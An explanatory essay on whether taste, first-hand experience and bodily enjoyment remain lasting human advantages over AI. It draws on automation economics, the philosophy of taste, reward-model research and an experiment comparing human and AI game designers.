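# Taste, first-hand experience and bodily enjoyment as lasting human advantages over AI

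## When an activity resists replacement by AI

Artificial intelligence now does a lot of work that used to require years of training, such as writing software, drafting contracts, reading medical scans and proving theorems. Some writers and economists argue that AI will not replace a few human goods, however capable it becomes. They most often name taste, first-hand experience and bodily pleasure. If they are right, these goods give people a human edge, meaning an advantage that makes a person's contribution wanted even when AI is available. An edge is durable if it survives further gains in AI capability. Although human edges are easy to find at any given moment, it is much harder to predict which ones will be durable.

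Taste is the ability to tell better from worse where no rule settles the matter. A woman choosing thirty of four hundred photographs for her sister's wedding album has no rule to follow, but some selections would plainly be better than others. Witnessed experience is what a person has lived through and can speak of first-hand. Reading every newspaper report of a flood doesn't give someone the witnessed experience of a neighbour who spent that night on the roof. Embodied enjoyment is pleasure that a subject feels through a body, such as the pleasure of swimming in a cold lake on a hot afternoon.

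### Routine and non-routine work

In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) made the earlier attempt to define the limits of automation that most influenced economists. They called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit programmed rules, as in keeping records or monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line, and non-routine if nobody understood the rules well enough to write them as code. They drew on the philosopher Michael Polanyi's observation that people know more than they can tell. A skilled driver, for example, cannot pass on the skill by explaining the theory of the motorcar. The paper's non-routine examples included medical diagnosis, legal writing, persuading, managing others and driving a truck.

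The reasoning behind the line was that a computer needs instructions, and a programmer can only write instructions that somebody can state. Computers would therefore take over the routine tasks and, by making those cheap, raise the value of the people who did everything else.

This explained the past rather well. Autor and his co-authors scored American jobs from 1960 to 1998 using a government dictionary that rates what each occupation demands, and set the 1960 average at the 50th percentile. By 1998 the average for non-routine work with other people had risen to about the 62nd percentile of the 1960 range, while routine mental work had fallen to about the 44th. The shifts were largest in the industries that computerised fastest.

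The 2003 paper was a poor guide to the future. Susskind (2018), in *Re-Thinking the Capabilities of Technology in Economics*, reviewed the supposedly safe tasks. Early driverless cars appeared two years after the 2003 paper. Software for assembling legal documents spread through the large law firms, and Stanford researchers built a system that judged from a photograph whether a skin blemish was cancerous, about as accurately as dermatologists.

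Economists disagreed about what had gone wrong. In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, Autor described machine learning as a way of inferring, from human examples, the rules that people follow but cannot state. On that view, the machines were still copying us, including the parts we could not explain. Susskind thinks this misses the main point, that the new systems often work out their own rules. The Stanford system compared each picture with patterns from 129,450 past cases, and we have no reason to suppose that a doctor's mind does anything similar. In 2016, AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, winning one game with a move that generations of experts had regarded as awful.

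Susskind's explanation seems the better one. Taste was defined above as telling better from worse where no rule settles it, which is very close to what Autor and his colleagues meant by non-routine. Anyone who argues that AI cannot have taste because nobody can write down the rules of taste is repeating the 2003 argument, which has already failed for diagnosis. There may be better arguments, but they would need a different premise.

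The 2003 paper repeatedly qualifies its claims with phrases like "at present", and a footnote excludes neural networks, the forerunners of today's systems, as still under development. Autor's view has since changed considerably. In *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs*, Autor (2024) calls AI's strengths "precisely the inverse" of those of older computers, because AI is good at tacit knowledge but unreliable with facts and rules.

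The second half of that description has also dated quickly. In November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians ran several checkers over it and confirmed that every step was valid. OpenAI says its GPT-6 Astra model can do office work such as filling in forms, updating customer records, analysing scientific data and building websites. Doing a whole job to a professional standard is still harder for AI. The research group Epoch AI gave leading models the tasks its own staff do and marked the results as it would mark an employee's. Hong, Burnham and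 Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average, and did worse on open-ended tasks that call for judgment than on clearly defined ones such as coding. They count 65% as a fail, since a manager would have sent every piece back. But they also dropped one task from the test, drawing a basic chart, because a model now usually gets it right first time and Epoch has partly handed that work over. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two newest from Anthropic and OpenAI, and found that none reached the employee standard.

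### Ability, definition and preference

An activity may resist replacement by AI because AI cannot yet do it (ability), because it would not be the same activity if a machine did it (definition), or because people want a human to do it even though a machine could (preference). Improvements in AI affect these reasons very differently.

The first reason people give for an activity resisting replacement is that AI can't do it, but this is also the least reliable reason. The AI researcher Wei, in *What's left for humans?*, gives two examples of missing abilities, models that clicked clumsily on web pages designed for human eyes and robots without the fingers and thumbs that most of the physical world is built for. Wei expected both gaps to close, and the first is closing fast. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes a task, compared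 with 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes for its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

Physical skills are taking longer to replace. In August 2026 a humanoid robot in Beijing ran 100 metres in 9.39 seconds, faster than any human ever has. Popa (2026), in *A humanoid robot just beat Usain Bolt's 100m record*, notes that robot builders consider sprinting the easy part of the problem. The day's other events supported this view. The sprinters stopped by slamming into a cushion and left on stretchers, and CBS News' *Chinese robot beats Usain Bolt's 100-meter sprint world record* (2026) describes other robots tripping, smashing to pieces and catching fire.

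The same race shows how an activity can resist replacement by definition. Xinhua's *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing* (2026) opens with the robot beating the record, then gives the men's world record as 9.58 seconds, set by Usain Bolt in 2009. The record is for the fastest man, so a faster robot no more takes it from Bolt than a car does. A human sprint record and a concert by human players are both human-intrinsic goods, which by definition include a human's part in them. This reason for resisting replacement holds however capable machines become.

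Defining a good as human-intrinsic, meaning that a human must be involved in producing it, gives it little protection, because anyone can define a good that way. A memo typed by a human typist fits the definition, but typing pools still closed. The definition guarantees that a human will be involved if people want the good, but not that people will want it. Human chess kept its audience after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, while hardly anyone pays to watch people do long division.

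So definition is usually not enough without preference, and preference is the hardest of these reasons to identify, because people often give an ability reason and call it a preference. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the person would still choose the human if the machine's result were exactly as good. A patient who wants a human doctor because she thinks human doctors make fewer mistakes has an ability reason, which should no longer apply once the machine makes fewer. A patient who wants another person in the room when she gets bad news may not care about error rates.

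More capable AI can completely remove a reason for preferring humans that rests on ability. The one difficult case is private knowledge. Wei points out that matchmakers and dealers in expensive houses rely on information that never reaches the public, and a more capable model would still lack access to it, though any one of them could disclose it by typing it into a chatbot. Greater capability affects a genuine preference for humans indirectly, by increasing what people must give up in money or quality to keep it. Few people would insist on a human whatever the difference in cost or quality, and someone who happily pays a little extra for a human tutor may reconsider when the machine costs a hundredth as much and teaches twice as fast. How strong such preferences are is an empirical question.

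### A restaurant meal

Most activities combine taste, first-hand experience and bodily enjoyment. Dinner at a restaurant involves a recipe, a cook, a host, a diner and perhaps a critic, and the reasons for wanting a human differ for each.

Recipes have the weakest claim to resisting replacement by AI. In 2003, Autor and colleagues listed mixing and baking ingredients according to recipes as an example of routine manual work, so following a recipe already counted as something a machine could do. Writing one did not, but a language model can now produce a workable recipe in seconds. Whether it can tell a workable recipe from an excellent one is a question about taste, but still a question about ability. A person is required by definition only if the menu promises somebody's grandmother's recipe, since that recipe must come from an actual grandmother.

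Cooking also resists replacement mostly because of ability, but the protection is uneven. Autor and colleagues cite the economist Herbert Simon's remark that controlling the environment can substitute for flexibility, so a machine with limited dexterity can work well in a room built for it. That suggests machines will take over the fryer in a chain restaurant well before the stove in a cramped bistro. The Beijing games already included contests in hospitality and household work. Preference also matters, since some diners will want a human cook even when a robot's food is as good, and definition matters when a menu says "made by hand".

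Machines can already do part of the host's job. In 2013 Autor and another economist, David Dorn, judged that machines could not readily take orders and wait on tables. Later that year, as Susskind recounts, the American chains Chili's and Applebee's announced 100,000 tablets that would let customers order and pay without a waiter. A tablet does not welcome guests, but neither does a cash machine, and most bank customers turned out to want the cash more than the conversation. Some guests, however, come to be recognised and looked after by a person. Wei similarly argues that it means more when a teacher remembers your name than when software does, because software remembers names perfectly. The host's advantage therefore depends on how many guests prefer a person.

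Restaurant critics predict whether readers will enjoy a restaurant, and they report on meals they have eaten. Readers seldom separate these two jobs. A model that has read every review in the city might predict better than any critic, so the human's position in that job depends on ability. A model can also write "the duck was dry on Tuesday", but it did not eat the duck. First-hand testimony here is human by definition, at least until someone builds a machine that can eat a meal. Whether readers want the testimony or would settle for the prediction is, again, a matter of preference.

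In *The human biological advantage over AI*, Stewart (2024) argues that only a creature with a central nervous system can feel joy or pain, and that engineers cannot manufacture or simulate such a system. If he is right, AI would never be able to enjoy a meal. That may be true, but it depends on a disputed view about which physical things can feel. Eating resists replacement even if he is wrong. Suppose a robot could enjoy a duck dinner as much as any human diner. If the robot ate the dinner, the diner would still go home hungry, because he wanted to eat it himself.

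The eater is therefore the safest person in the restaurant, and the only one who leaves with less money than he came with.

### Valuable, valued and paid

An activity is valuable to the person doing it if it makes their own life go better, as eating duck can. Others value it if they want that person to do it, as when someone cooks Sunday lunch for the family without pay. It is paid if someone gives money for it, as when a restaurant employs a cook.

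Pay is a rather poor measure of a job's importance. Autor compares air traffic controllers with crossing guards, who also make quick decisions that prevent fatal collisions. In 2022 the median American controller earned $132,250 and the median crossing guard $33,380. Autor explains that expertise earns a premium when a task requires it and few people have it. Controllers train for years, while most states require no formal training for crossing guards. Restaurant servers are also among the lowest-paid workers for this reason, even though older kinds of computers could never do their job.

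This is a problem for anyone who hopes to earn a living from the human advantages that look safest from AI, because those advantages are so common. Nearly everybody can enjoy a meal, and every adult has decades of first-hand experience. The neighbour on the roof may have a rare account to sell, but only once and to one documentary maker.

Arguments about AI easily confuse an activity's value to the person doing it with its economic value. For example, someone observes that a machine will never taste a peach, then concludes that people will always have something to offer the economy. The observation is about what is valuable to the person eating the peach. The conclusion requires other people to want that person's eating, or something that depends on it, and to pay for it even though almost anyone else could supply the same. Wei is right that human presence counts both in a teacher who remembers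 your name and in a parent who supports you, but only the teacher earns a salary.

People also make the opposite mistake of concluding that something is worthless because nobody will pay for it. A retired man may grow tomatoes that are worse than the supermarket's and cost him more, but he doesn't need to sell them for growing them to be worthwhile.

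## What taste is, and the argument that it will stay human

Many people in the technology industry now expect to earn their living from taste, but they seldom say which kind they mean. The word covers three abilities, and a person can have some without the others. Predictive taste is knowing what other people will like. Normative taste is judging what people ought to like, by a standard the judge asks others to accept. Personal taste is having one's own likes and choosing by them.

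Suppose a buyer for a chain of gift shops can't stand scented candles, but every autumn she orders thousands in the right scents, and they sell out by Christmas. She has excellent predictive taste, which doesn't depend on her personal taste. People do call this skill taste. Immanuel Kant observed in the *Critique of Judgment* (1790) that we credit a host with taste if he entertains so well that he pleases every guest, though he is only applying rules of thumb about what people tend to enjoy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment* (2003) makes a similar point about food experts, who know what will please a certain kind of palate. If most people hate the dish, that alone shows the expert was wrong.

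A critic who defends a film that audiences walked out of is claiming that they should have stayed. She may have predicted that they would leave, and box-office figures can't refute her claim. She also needn't enjoy the film more than other films. Venkatesh Rao admits in *The Taste Essay* that he can tell good cinema from bad but watches Marvel films anyway, because he watches films to switch off.

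A diner who sits down with no idea what he wants, reads the menu and chooses the lamb is using personal taste. He is choosing only for himself, not predicting what other people will order or judging what they should order. He may have discovered a preference he already had, or formed one as he read. If he already wanted lamb, a model with a record of his past dinners might have identified that preference before he did. If he formed it as he read, there was no preference to identify beforehand, though the model might still have predicted his choice.

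### Hume, Kant and Bourdieu on good taste

Normative taste needs a standard, or the critic is only saying what she likes. In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), David Hume began with two common beliefs that conflict. One is that beauty lies in the beholder's mind, so nobody's liking can be mistaken. The other is that anyone who called the minor poet John Ogilby Milton's equal would be talking nonsense.

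Hume argued that some people judge art better than others. A true judge has good sense and delicate feeling, has practised on many works and compared them, and is free of prejudice. The joint verdict of such judges is the standard of taste. Hume used "delicacy" to mean noticing what others miss, and illustrated it with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a barrel, and one says it is good apart from a hint of leather, while the other says it is good apart from a hint of iron. The company laughs at both until somebody empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong. Hume didn't expect judges to agree about everything. He left room for personal taste, so a reader might love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty without being wrong at any age.

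The usual objection, which Windsor (2023) sets out in *Not Circular*, is that this account is circular because good art is whatever true judges approve of, and we recognise true judges by their approval of good art. The philosopher Peter Kivy tried to limit the problem by pointing out that we can check for good sense and lack of prejudice without mentioning art. Delicacy is harder to check, since a poem contains no physical evidence that could confirm what a critic claims to detect in it. Windsor's solution is the test of time. Homer pleased the Athenians and was still pleasing Londoners two thousand years later, so we can pick out some good works without asking any critic, infer from them what tends to please, and then see who notices those qualities in other works. This breaks the circle, but it is slow, and a critic who is sound on Homer may be hopeless on a new film.

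The test of time has left a long written record, and language models were trained on much of it. *The Algorithmic Eye*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes that a language model could be Hume's true critic. A model has certainly compared more books than any human judge, but it has also absorbed the prejudices of the people who wrote about them, and nobody knows whether it has feelings, let alone delicate ones. Hume's judge feels pleasure in the work and reports it. A model without feelings could at best predict what such judges would say, which is predictive taste applied to a very small audience. Those predictions may still be enough for a reader who just wants to know what to read next.

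Kant distinguished finding a thing beautiful from merely liking it, as one likes a wine. Someone who calls a thing beautiful demands that others agree, and thinks less of their taste if they don't. But the judgment has to rest on the judge's own response, and Kant ruled out basing it on a "collection of votes". According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2004), it follows that a judgment of taste can never just report how other people respond. On this account, a system that has tallied every review ever written has not yet judged anything, and neither has a person who repeats a newspaper review. Human taste is then irreplaceable by definition, just as only a human can hold a human sprint record, but that doesn't establish whether anyone would miss first-hand judgment if it were gone.

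In *Distinction*, a study of French tastes in the twentieth century, the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu argued that people's tastes follow from their social class, and that acquiring good taste largely means learning the codes of the elite. Celine Nguyen, in *Why We Like Things*, finds this too jaded. She cites the literary scholar Joshua Landy, who grants that other people influence our choices but says they can't make the choices for us, since there are too many of them and they disagree. This is a fair answer to the claim that nobody's taste is their own, but it doesn't address the claim that the right upbringing makes some people's taste count for more.

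If Bourdieu is even partly right, some of the value of taste comes from other people not having it. An AI that gave everyone the taste of a Paris gallery owner would make that taste useless as a mark of distinction, and the gallery owners would adopt different tastes. People could keep competing for distinction in this way however capable AI became. But this competition produces a loser for every winner, so it is a poor source of lasting advantage for a whole workforce.

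### The argument and its advocates

In February 2026 Paul Graham, co-founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator, predicted that taste would matter more in the age of AI, because once everyone can make things, "the big differentiator is what you choose to make". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote the same month that "Taste is a new core skill". *Have good taste?* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) collects these remarks and similar ones from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who wants the people who recruit OpenAI's researchers to have taste, and from Dane Knecht of the internet company Cloudflare, who thinks the hard part is knowing what to build now that building is easy.

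Silicon Valley's favourite example is the record producer Rick Rubin. In a January 2023 CBS News interview, *In Shangri-La with music producer Rick Rubin*, he said that he barely played an instrument, couldn't work a soundboard and knew nothing about music. When the interviewer asked what people were paying him for, Rubin cited "the confidence that I have in my taste" and his ability to express what he felt.

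He was talking about music, but two years later he extended the idea to AI in an interview with Ben Horowitz, Marc Andreessen and colleagues (2025), transcribed in Metacast's *Rick Rubin*. He argues there that people go to an artist for a point of view, and that "The AI doesn't have a point of view" beyond the one its user gives it. Rubin has nothing against the technology, which he compares to a guitar or a sampler, and he has published an ebook made with Claude (The Irish Times, *The AI vibe coding as punk rock gambit is frankly bleak*, 2026).

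None of these people spells the argument out, but it seems to need four premises:

1. AI makes it cheap to produce things, so value moves from making to choosing.
2. Choosing well needs taste.
3. AI lacks taste.
4. Other people will pay for a human's taste.

Critics have noticed that Altman and Brockman sell the product that is making other work cheaper. The literary scholar Leif Weatherby told Nguyen that the talk of taste comes from anxiety among industry leaders, whose tools are taking over the skills that used to justify their jobs. Kyle Chayka, in *Why tech bros are obsessed with "taste"*, calls it "taste-washing", an attempt to make anti-humanist technology look humane. The critics may be right about the motives, but the premises of the argument for taste could still be true.

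### From making to choosing

The claim that value moves from making to choosing has a precedent. Nguyen recounts that in the 1830s Britain led the world in manufacturing, yet French products dominated the luxury market. The politician William Ewart attributed this to French good taste, and in 1835 he asked Parliament to find ways to spread good taste in Britain. Public design schools and museums such as the V&A followed.

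Cheap production can make good design more valuable. But the factories of the 1830s couldn't design anything, whereas a model that generates four hundred pictures can also rank them. Graham's prediction has the same form as the one Autor and his colleagues made in 2003, and people benefit only as long as machines can't do the choosing.

Machines already do a lot of choosing. *Taste Is Not a Moat*, a software engineer's blog post, gives the example of TikTok, which combines millions of swipes, skips and replays into a feed that works much like taste, although no single swipe shows any. Even if choosing becomes more valuable, few people may benefit. The same post describes marketing teams shrinking and one designer steering work that five used to produce. The investor Will Manidis dislikes even the jobs that remain. In his essay *Against Taste*, quoted in The Star's *Is taste the one thing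 AI can't replace?*, he calls the idea a "fundamental demotion" because it leaves people evaluating what a machine has already made.

Choosing well doesn't always take taste. When Marissa Mayer was an executive at Google, she had her team test 41 shades of blue on users, so the team could choose one without judging which looked best. Testing works when the options already exist, each is easy to try, and the result comes back quickly.

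Rubin's best story is about picking something he hadn't been asked to judge. In 1993 Tom Petty sent him a tape of about five new songs, none of which moved him. Between two of them Petty had played a stray guitar riff, apparently to warm up. Rubin drove to Petty's house and told him to turn the riff into a song, and it became "Mary Jane's Last Dance". Testing the songs on listeners would not have identified the riff, because it wasn't part of any of them.

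Evan Spiegel, who runs Snap, describes taste in product design as anticipating what people want. Rubin says "The audience comes last", because audiences only know what has come before. Both rely on taste in their work, but Spiegel is describing predictive taste, while Rubin's description is much closer to personal taste.

### Whether AI lacks taste

Weatherby thinks AI already has taste of a sort. He argues that language models contain judgments of taste because their training material includes literary criticism and people's ratings of which answers are better. Matt Shumer, who runs OthersideAI, makes a similar argument: "If an AI can train on it, it can learn it." The models have probably learned some taste, but it would take experiments to find out how much.

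In early 2025, Luke Drago's *The Future of Taste* gave a more careful reason for doubt, arguing that taste is hard to train because the feedback is slow and subjective. Code can be checked against correct answers, but nobody can judge the answer to "which company should I start?" for years. To train a model on that question, engineers might have to let it found companies, including some it predicted would fail, and then wait. Drago was unsure, and closed by wondering whether the next model would have better taste than everyone. The difficulty still seems real for founding companies, but it is much smaller for headlines, which ten thousand readers can judge within hours.

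*Taste Is Not a Moat* raises the separate problem that an advantage in taste shrinks with each new model, even if people's taste stays just as good. In business, a moat is a barrier that keeps competitors out for good. In finance, alpha is a return above the market's, and it fades as others copy the strategy. The post classes taste as alpha because a person's judgment is worth only the difference between their choice and the model's default.

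Using the advantage also reduces it. When a marketer explains why three of the system's twenty drafts feel wrong, the system applies her explanation to the next hundred. Customers click on the best of those, competitors imitate them, and later models learn from the results. The advantage should shrink fastest where clicks are a good measure of success. The post gives no measurement of how quickly anyone's edge has shrunk, and the gap could shrink without ever closing.

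Nguyen takes this argument seriously and describes her own education in the same terms. As a teenager she scrolled through many posters, magazines and websites, and later her teachers and colleagues corrected her work, much as engineers train a model on a lot of data and then refine it with human feedback. She argues that she differs from a model because she is selective. Anthropic's models were trained on at least 482,460 books, judging by the company's 2025 settlement with authors, yet Claude Opus 4.8 has not written a story that Nguyen enjoys more than those of Lydia Davis, who has almost certainly read fewer books. People also learn from things that look irrelevant. When Nguyen was new to software design, she spent her time looking at Belgian fashion from the 1990s. The mathematician June Huh dropped out of school to become a poet, and later won a Fields Medal.

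This reply is weaker than it looks. Needing fewer books shows that people learn more efficiently, but a model might reach the same level by reading more. Opus 4.8 is no longer Anthropic's best model, and a dull story is a failure of writing. A model might write badly and still recognise a good story. Drago found something like this in 2025, when the Claude model he used was much better at criticising his drafts than at producing its own. Engineers could also train a model on a narrow and eccentric selection of material. The hard part is knowing which selection would help, and people don't know that either.

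Rao draws a more useful distinction, between connoisseurship and taste. He argues that much of what passes for taste is connoisseurship, the ability to reproduce the judgments of an established culture, such as ranking wines roughly as the wine magazines do. He expects engineers to be able to train that into AI and produce "zombie connoisseurs as good as any human ones". He reserves the word taste for aesthetic choices that somebody doesn't want you to make. His example is Mrs Higgins in Shaw's *Pygmalion*, who in her youth understood the fashions of Victorian society perfectly and dressed against them. Choices like hers can lose the chooser friends or standing, and Rao thinks an AI would have to face losses of that kind before it could have taste. Taking the risk shows that the chooser is sincere, but it is less clear whether it makes the choice better, since plenty of people have risked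 their reputations on bad ones.

### Paying for someone else's taste

Taste gives humans an economic advantage only if AI lacks a kind of taste that other people will pay for, and arguments for this advantage tend to change what they mean by "taste" partway through. Shops and studios pay for predictive taste, but AI can learn that kind most easily because sales and clicks supply the feedback. AI more plausibly lacks personal taste, but nobody pays a stranger just to like something. Normative taste falls between the two. Readers do pay for critics and editors whose judgment they trust above their own, though a handful of them can serve a whole country.

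Musicians pay Rubin to tell them what he likes because what he likes has turned out well for four decades, for Johnny Cash among many others. In *But where does taste come from?*, Christine Lemmer-Webber (2026) adds that Rubin and Steve Jobs held powerful positions and chose among the work of exceptionally skilled people, while someone who chooses among a language model's outputs is choosing among averages. This oversimplifies language models, since users can push them a long way from the average with detailed instructions. But the point about Rubin is a good one, since he worked with musicians as skilled as Tom Petty.

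### Choices that remain one's own

A person can also take responsibility for a choice. The design studio Big Medium summarizes an essay by Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, about the right to resist optimization. In Big Medium's summary, a machine given design principles can judge taste perfectly well, but people remain special because they can stand behind what they create, answer for it and love it. By this account, audiences fill IMAX cinemas because Christopher Nolan, a director they trust, championed the format.

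Being accountable for a choice is different from making it well. If the gift-shop buyer lets a model pick the candles and they don't sell, she still has to explain herself to her boss. Better predictions won't remove that role, because the boss wants a person to hold responsible. But the role calls for authority more than taste, because a buyer who approves whatever the model suggests is as accountable for the candles as one who has smelled them all.

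Personal taste is safer, because nobody has to be good at it. Even if a model always correctly predicts that the diner will order the lamb, he still makes the choice, just as he would if his wife had been predicting it for thirty years. Nguyen always orders a cardamom pastry in cafés, a habit she picked up while living with a girlfriend who grew up speaking Swedish at home. A model with access to her receipts could predict that order, but she would still be the one who likes the pastry and can decide to try something else.

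The diner could lose the choice in other ways. If the model shows him its prediction before he opens the menu, he may simply take the suggestion, and nobody can tell whether it predicted his taste or shaped it. If he lets it order for him every night, he may eat very well but gradually stop finding out what he likes. Brief's *on taste* compares deferring to a critic with reading the answers to a crossword, which gives you the solution but removes the reason for doing the puzzle. That argument is stronger for novels than for lunch, since many people would be happy never to choose their lunch again.

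### Whether taste needs practice

Lemmer-Webber believes taste comes from making things. You try something and dislike the result, have a lucky accident, or work around something you're bad at, and your preferences grow out of the style that emerges. If so, people who let AI do all the making will lose the taste they were counting on.

Rubin, who barely plays an instrument, is an awkward case for this view. Hume thought that judgment improves both with practice in an art and with frequent contemplation of its works. Jamey Gannon, a designer who teaches technology workers to direct AI, recommends watching every Wes Anderson film and spending an hour a day on Pinterest, neither of which involves making anything. So people can probably acquire taste without making things, though making may teach them things they wouldn't learn by looking, such as how hard an effect is to achieve. Josef Albers,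 who brought the teaching methods of the Bauhaus design school to America, had his students criticise one another's work and noted that this made them less inclined to overrate their own.

Lemmer-Webber also claims that using AI dulls a person's existing taste. The evidence is a blog post called *Taste Is All That's Left*, which readers complained sounded machine-written. Its author reread it, was appalled, and explained that a year of reading and working beside language models had led them to absorb the models' cadence. One case doesn't prove much, and the author could still hear the problem once a friend mentioned it, but had missed it while writing, when a writer most needs taste.

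Beginners may be losing the chance to practise for other reasons. Addy Osmani's *Earning taste and judgment* cites figures from the job site Indeed showing that junior and standard technology roles have fallen by 34% since early 2020, against 19% for senior and managerial ones. That period starts well before ChatGPT existed, so AI can't be the whole cause. Still, if people used to acquire judgment by doing junior work, firms that hire only people who already have it will eventually run short of them. The human advantage in taste could then shrink even if AI stopped improving.

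## How well AI predicts and satisfies human taste

Human taste earns money only while machines can't match it cheaply. Researchers can measure how close machines have come in predictive taste, because a prediction about what people will like turns out right or wrong. Normative taste, or judging what deserves to be liked, is harder to test because somebody has to decide which answers are right.

### From choices to scores

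Engineers can teach a model what people like without writing down any rules of taste. They start by showing a person two outputs, such as two pictures made for the same request, and asking which is better. Picking one is easier than scoring each out of ten, and it avoids the problem that people use the scale differently.

The engineers then turn the picks into scores, usually with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model gives every item a score, written r, and assumes that the chance of people preferring item a to item b depends only on the gap between the two scores:

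P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(r_a - r_b)))

Suppose picture a scores 2.4 and picture b scores 1.4. The gap is 1, so a should win with probability 1 / (1 + exp(-1)), or about 73% of the time. With no gap, each picture should win half the time. The higher-scoring picture should win 88% of the time with a gap of 2, and 95% with a gap of 3. Only the gaps affect the predictions, so adding ten to every score would change none of them.

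A computer finds the scores by starting with guesses and adjusting them until the formula makes the picks people actually made as likely as possible. The scores can also predict choices between pairs that nobody compared. If a is one point above b, and b is one point above c, then people should pick a over c 88% of the time. This only works if the group's preferences fit a single scale. The formula can't represent a group that mostly prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a.

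These scores apply only to the items people saw. To score new ones, engineers train a neural network, called a reward model, on the same picks. The model calculates a score for an output given the request. Training adjusts it until the output people chose in each pair tends to score higher than the one they rejected. The reward model can then rank a million pictures nobody has seen. Engineers can also use it to train the system that makes the pictures, by reinforcing those that score well.

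Toyota's research institute used the first part of this method on car wheels. In *Deconstructing Taste*, Hong, Li and colleagues (2026) showed 2,398 people pairs of wheels from a set of 80 and asked which one better fitted a word such as "rugged", "elegant" or "sporty". Each person judged 240 pairs, for a total of 575,520 picks across nine words. People agreed fairly well about which wheels looked sporty, as the wide spread of scores for that word shows. They agreed less about "aerodynamic", for which the scores were bunched together.

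### What the scores leave out

Hong and colleagues point out two possible explanations for wheels getting similar scores. People may have picked almost at random because no wheel looked especially aerodynamic to them. Or they may have had firm but opposite ideas about what aerodynamic wheels look like, with some favouring more openings and others fewer, so that their picks cancelled out.

Any gap between scores is ambiguous in the same way. If a beats b 73% of the time, everyone may lean slightly towards a, or 73 people in a hundred may love a while the other 27 can't stand it. The difference may not matter to a carmaker that can produce only one wheel design. It matters to the 27, because a system that always serves the higher-scoring option will give them the wrong one every time.

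Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, had 25 people rate each of 750 answers to open-ended requests, then compared those ratings with scores from reward models and from language models acting as judges. The automatic scores matched the human average less closely where people disagreed, and also where the answers were about equally good. Part of the drop for similarly good answers is a statistical effect, because any two sets of scores agree less once you remove the easy cases. Still, the automatic judges are least reliable on close calls, where a person with taste would be most useful.

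Averaging also preserves habits that most raters share. According to *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026), reward models for pictures favour attractive faces, and the bias seems to appear only after a model has trained on human preferences. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) reports that adjusting pictures to score higher on two popular reward models turned people of varied appearance White.

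Reward models can also penalise deliberate artistic choices. *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression* (2025) reports that HPSv3, a reward model for pictures, scored intentionally blurred or grainy photographs below clean, polished pictures, even when the request was for blur or grain.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) explains that a reward model that learned people's preferences perfectly would still favour the conventional, because people comparing two answers tend to pick the more typical one, even when both are equally correct. More data therefore wouldn't remove this bias. It would be a serious defect in an art critic, but it is close to what the job requires of a gift-shop buyer, who has to please most of her customers.

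### People against an AI game designer

In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested human taste against AI in a market where customers paid real money for small computer games. They ran three studies with 1,025 Americans from an online panel.

In the first study, 296 amateurs each designed three games. Each began as a plain black-and-white game, such as one with falling blocks or a bat and ball. The designer told an AI coding agent what to change, played the new version, and repeated this twice. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Opus 4.8, wrote all the code, so designers could succeed on their ideas and judgment alone.

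The AI designer had fewer chances. Conlon and Schwardmann gave another Anthropic model, Sonnet 4.6, the same basic games and a single prompt to make each game "much more creative, engaging, and fun to play". Its one-paragraph reply went to the same coding agent. The AI designer never tried out the result or got a second attempt.

The amateurs then acted as customers. Each stated the most they would pay, up to a dollar, to play somebody else's redesigned game for at least a minute instead of the original. If a randomly drawn price was below that maximum, the customer paid the price and played the new game. Otherwise, the customer played the original for free. Customers did best by stating their true maximum, because overstating it risked paying more than the game was worth to them and understating it risked missing a bargain. The human designer received the customer's stated maximum as a bonus.

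Customers were willing to pay $0.47 on average for the AI's games and $0.37 for the human ones. That gap is 0.31 standard deviations, or nearly a third of the typical spread in what people offered.

Professionals did only slightly better than amateurs. For the second study, Conlon and Schwardmann recruited 180 people with creative jobs (51 in video games, 70 in graphic design and 59 in online content) to design games under the same rules. In the third study, 549 new customers valued a mixture of professional, amateur and AI games. They offered 0.16 standard deviations less for the professionals' games than for the AI's, and rated the AI's games as more fun, more polished and more creative. On an index of overall quality, the professionals' games scored 0.21 standard deviations below the AI's, and the amateurs' games scored 0.34 below.

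Conlon and Schwardmann compared human and AI offers at every tenth of the range, from the least wanted games to the most wanted, because an average can hide a few brilliant designers and a games market may not need many. The AI was ahead at every point except the lowest tenth, although some of the differences in the third study could be due to chance. The researchers had expected hundreds of different people to produce better extremes than one model answering the same prompt repeatedly, but they found no sign of this.

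This comparison stops at the 90th percentile, so it would still miss a designer who produces one wonderful game in five hundred. Almost every game in the first study also had exactly one customer, so a high offer may just mean that the customer was generous.

The designers wrongly expected customers to pay less for the AI's game than for their own. Amateurs predicted 9 cents less, and professionals predicted 17 cents less. Both groups reversed their forecasts after reading the AI's idea, before playing the game. Those who watched the AI work later designed games that customers rated as more fun and more creative, but these games still sold for less than the AI's, and the designers were slightly less proud of them.

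So the designers could recognise a better idea when they read one, which is a kind of taste, even though they hadn't come up with it themselves. The AI's message to the coding agent averaged 235 words, while a professional's messages for a whole game came to 89 words and an amateur's to 60. Conlon and Schwardmann suspect that the AI won partly by producing more ideas, since it can generate them with almost no effort.

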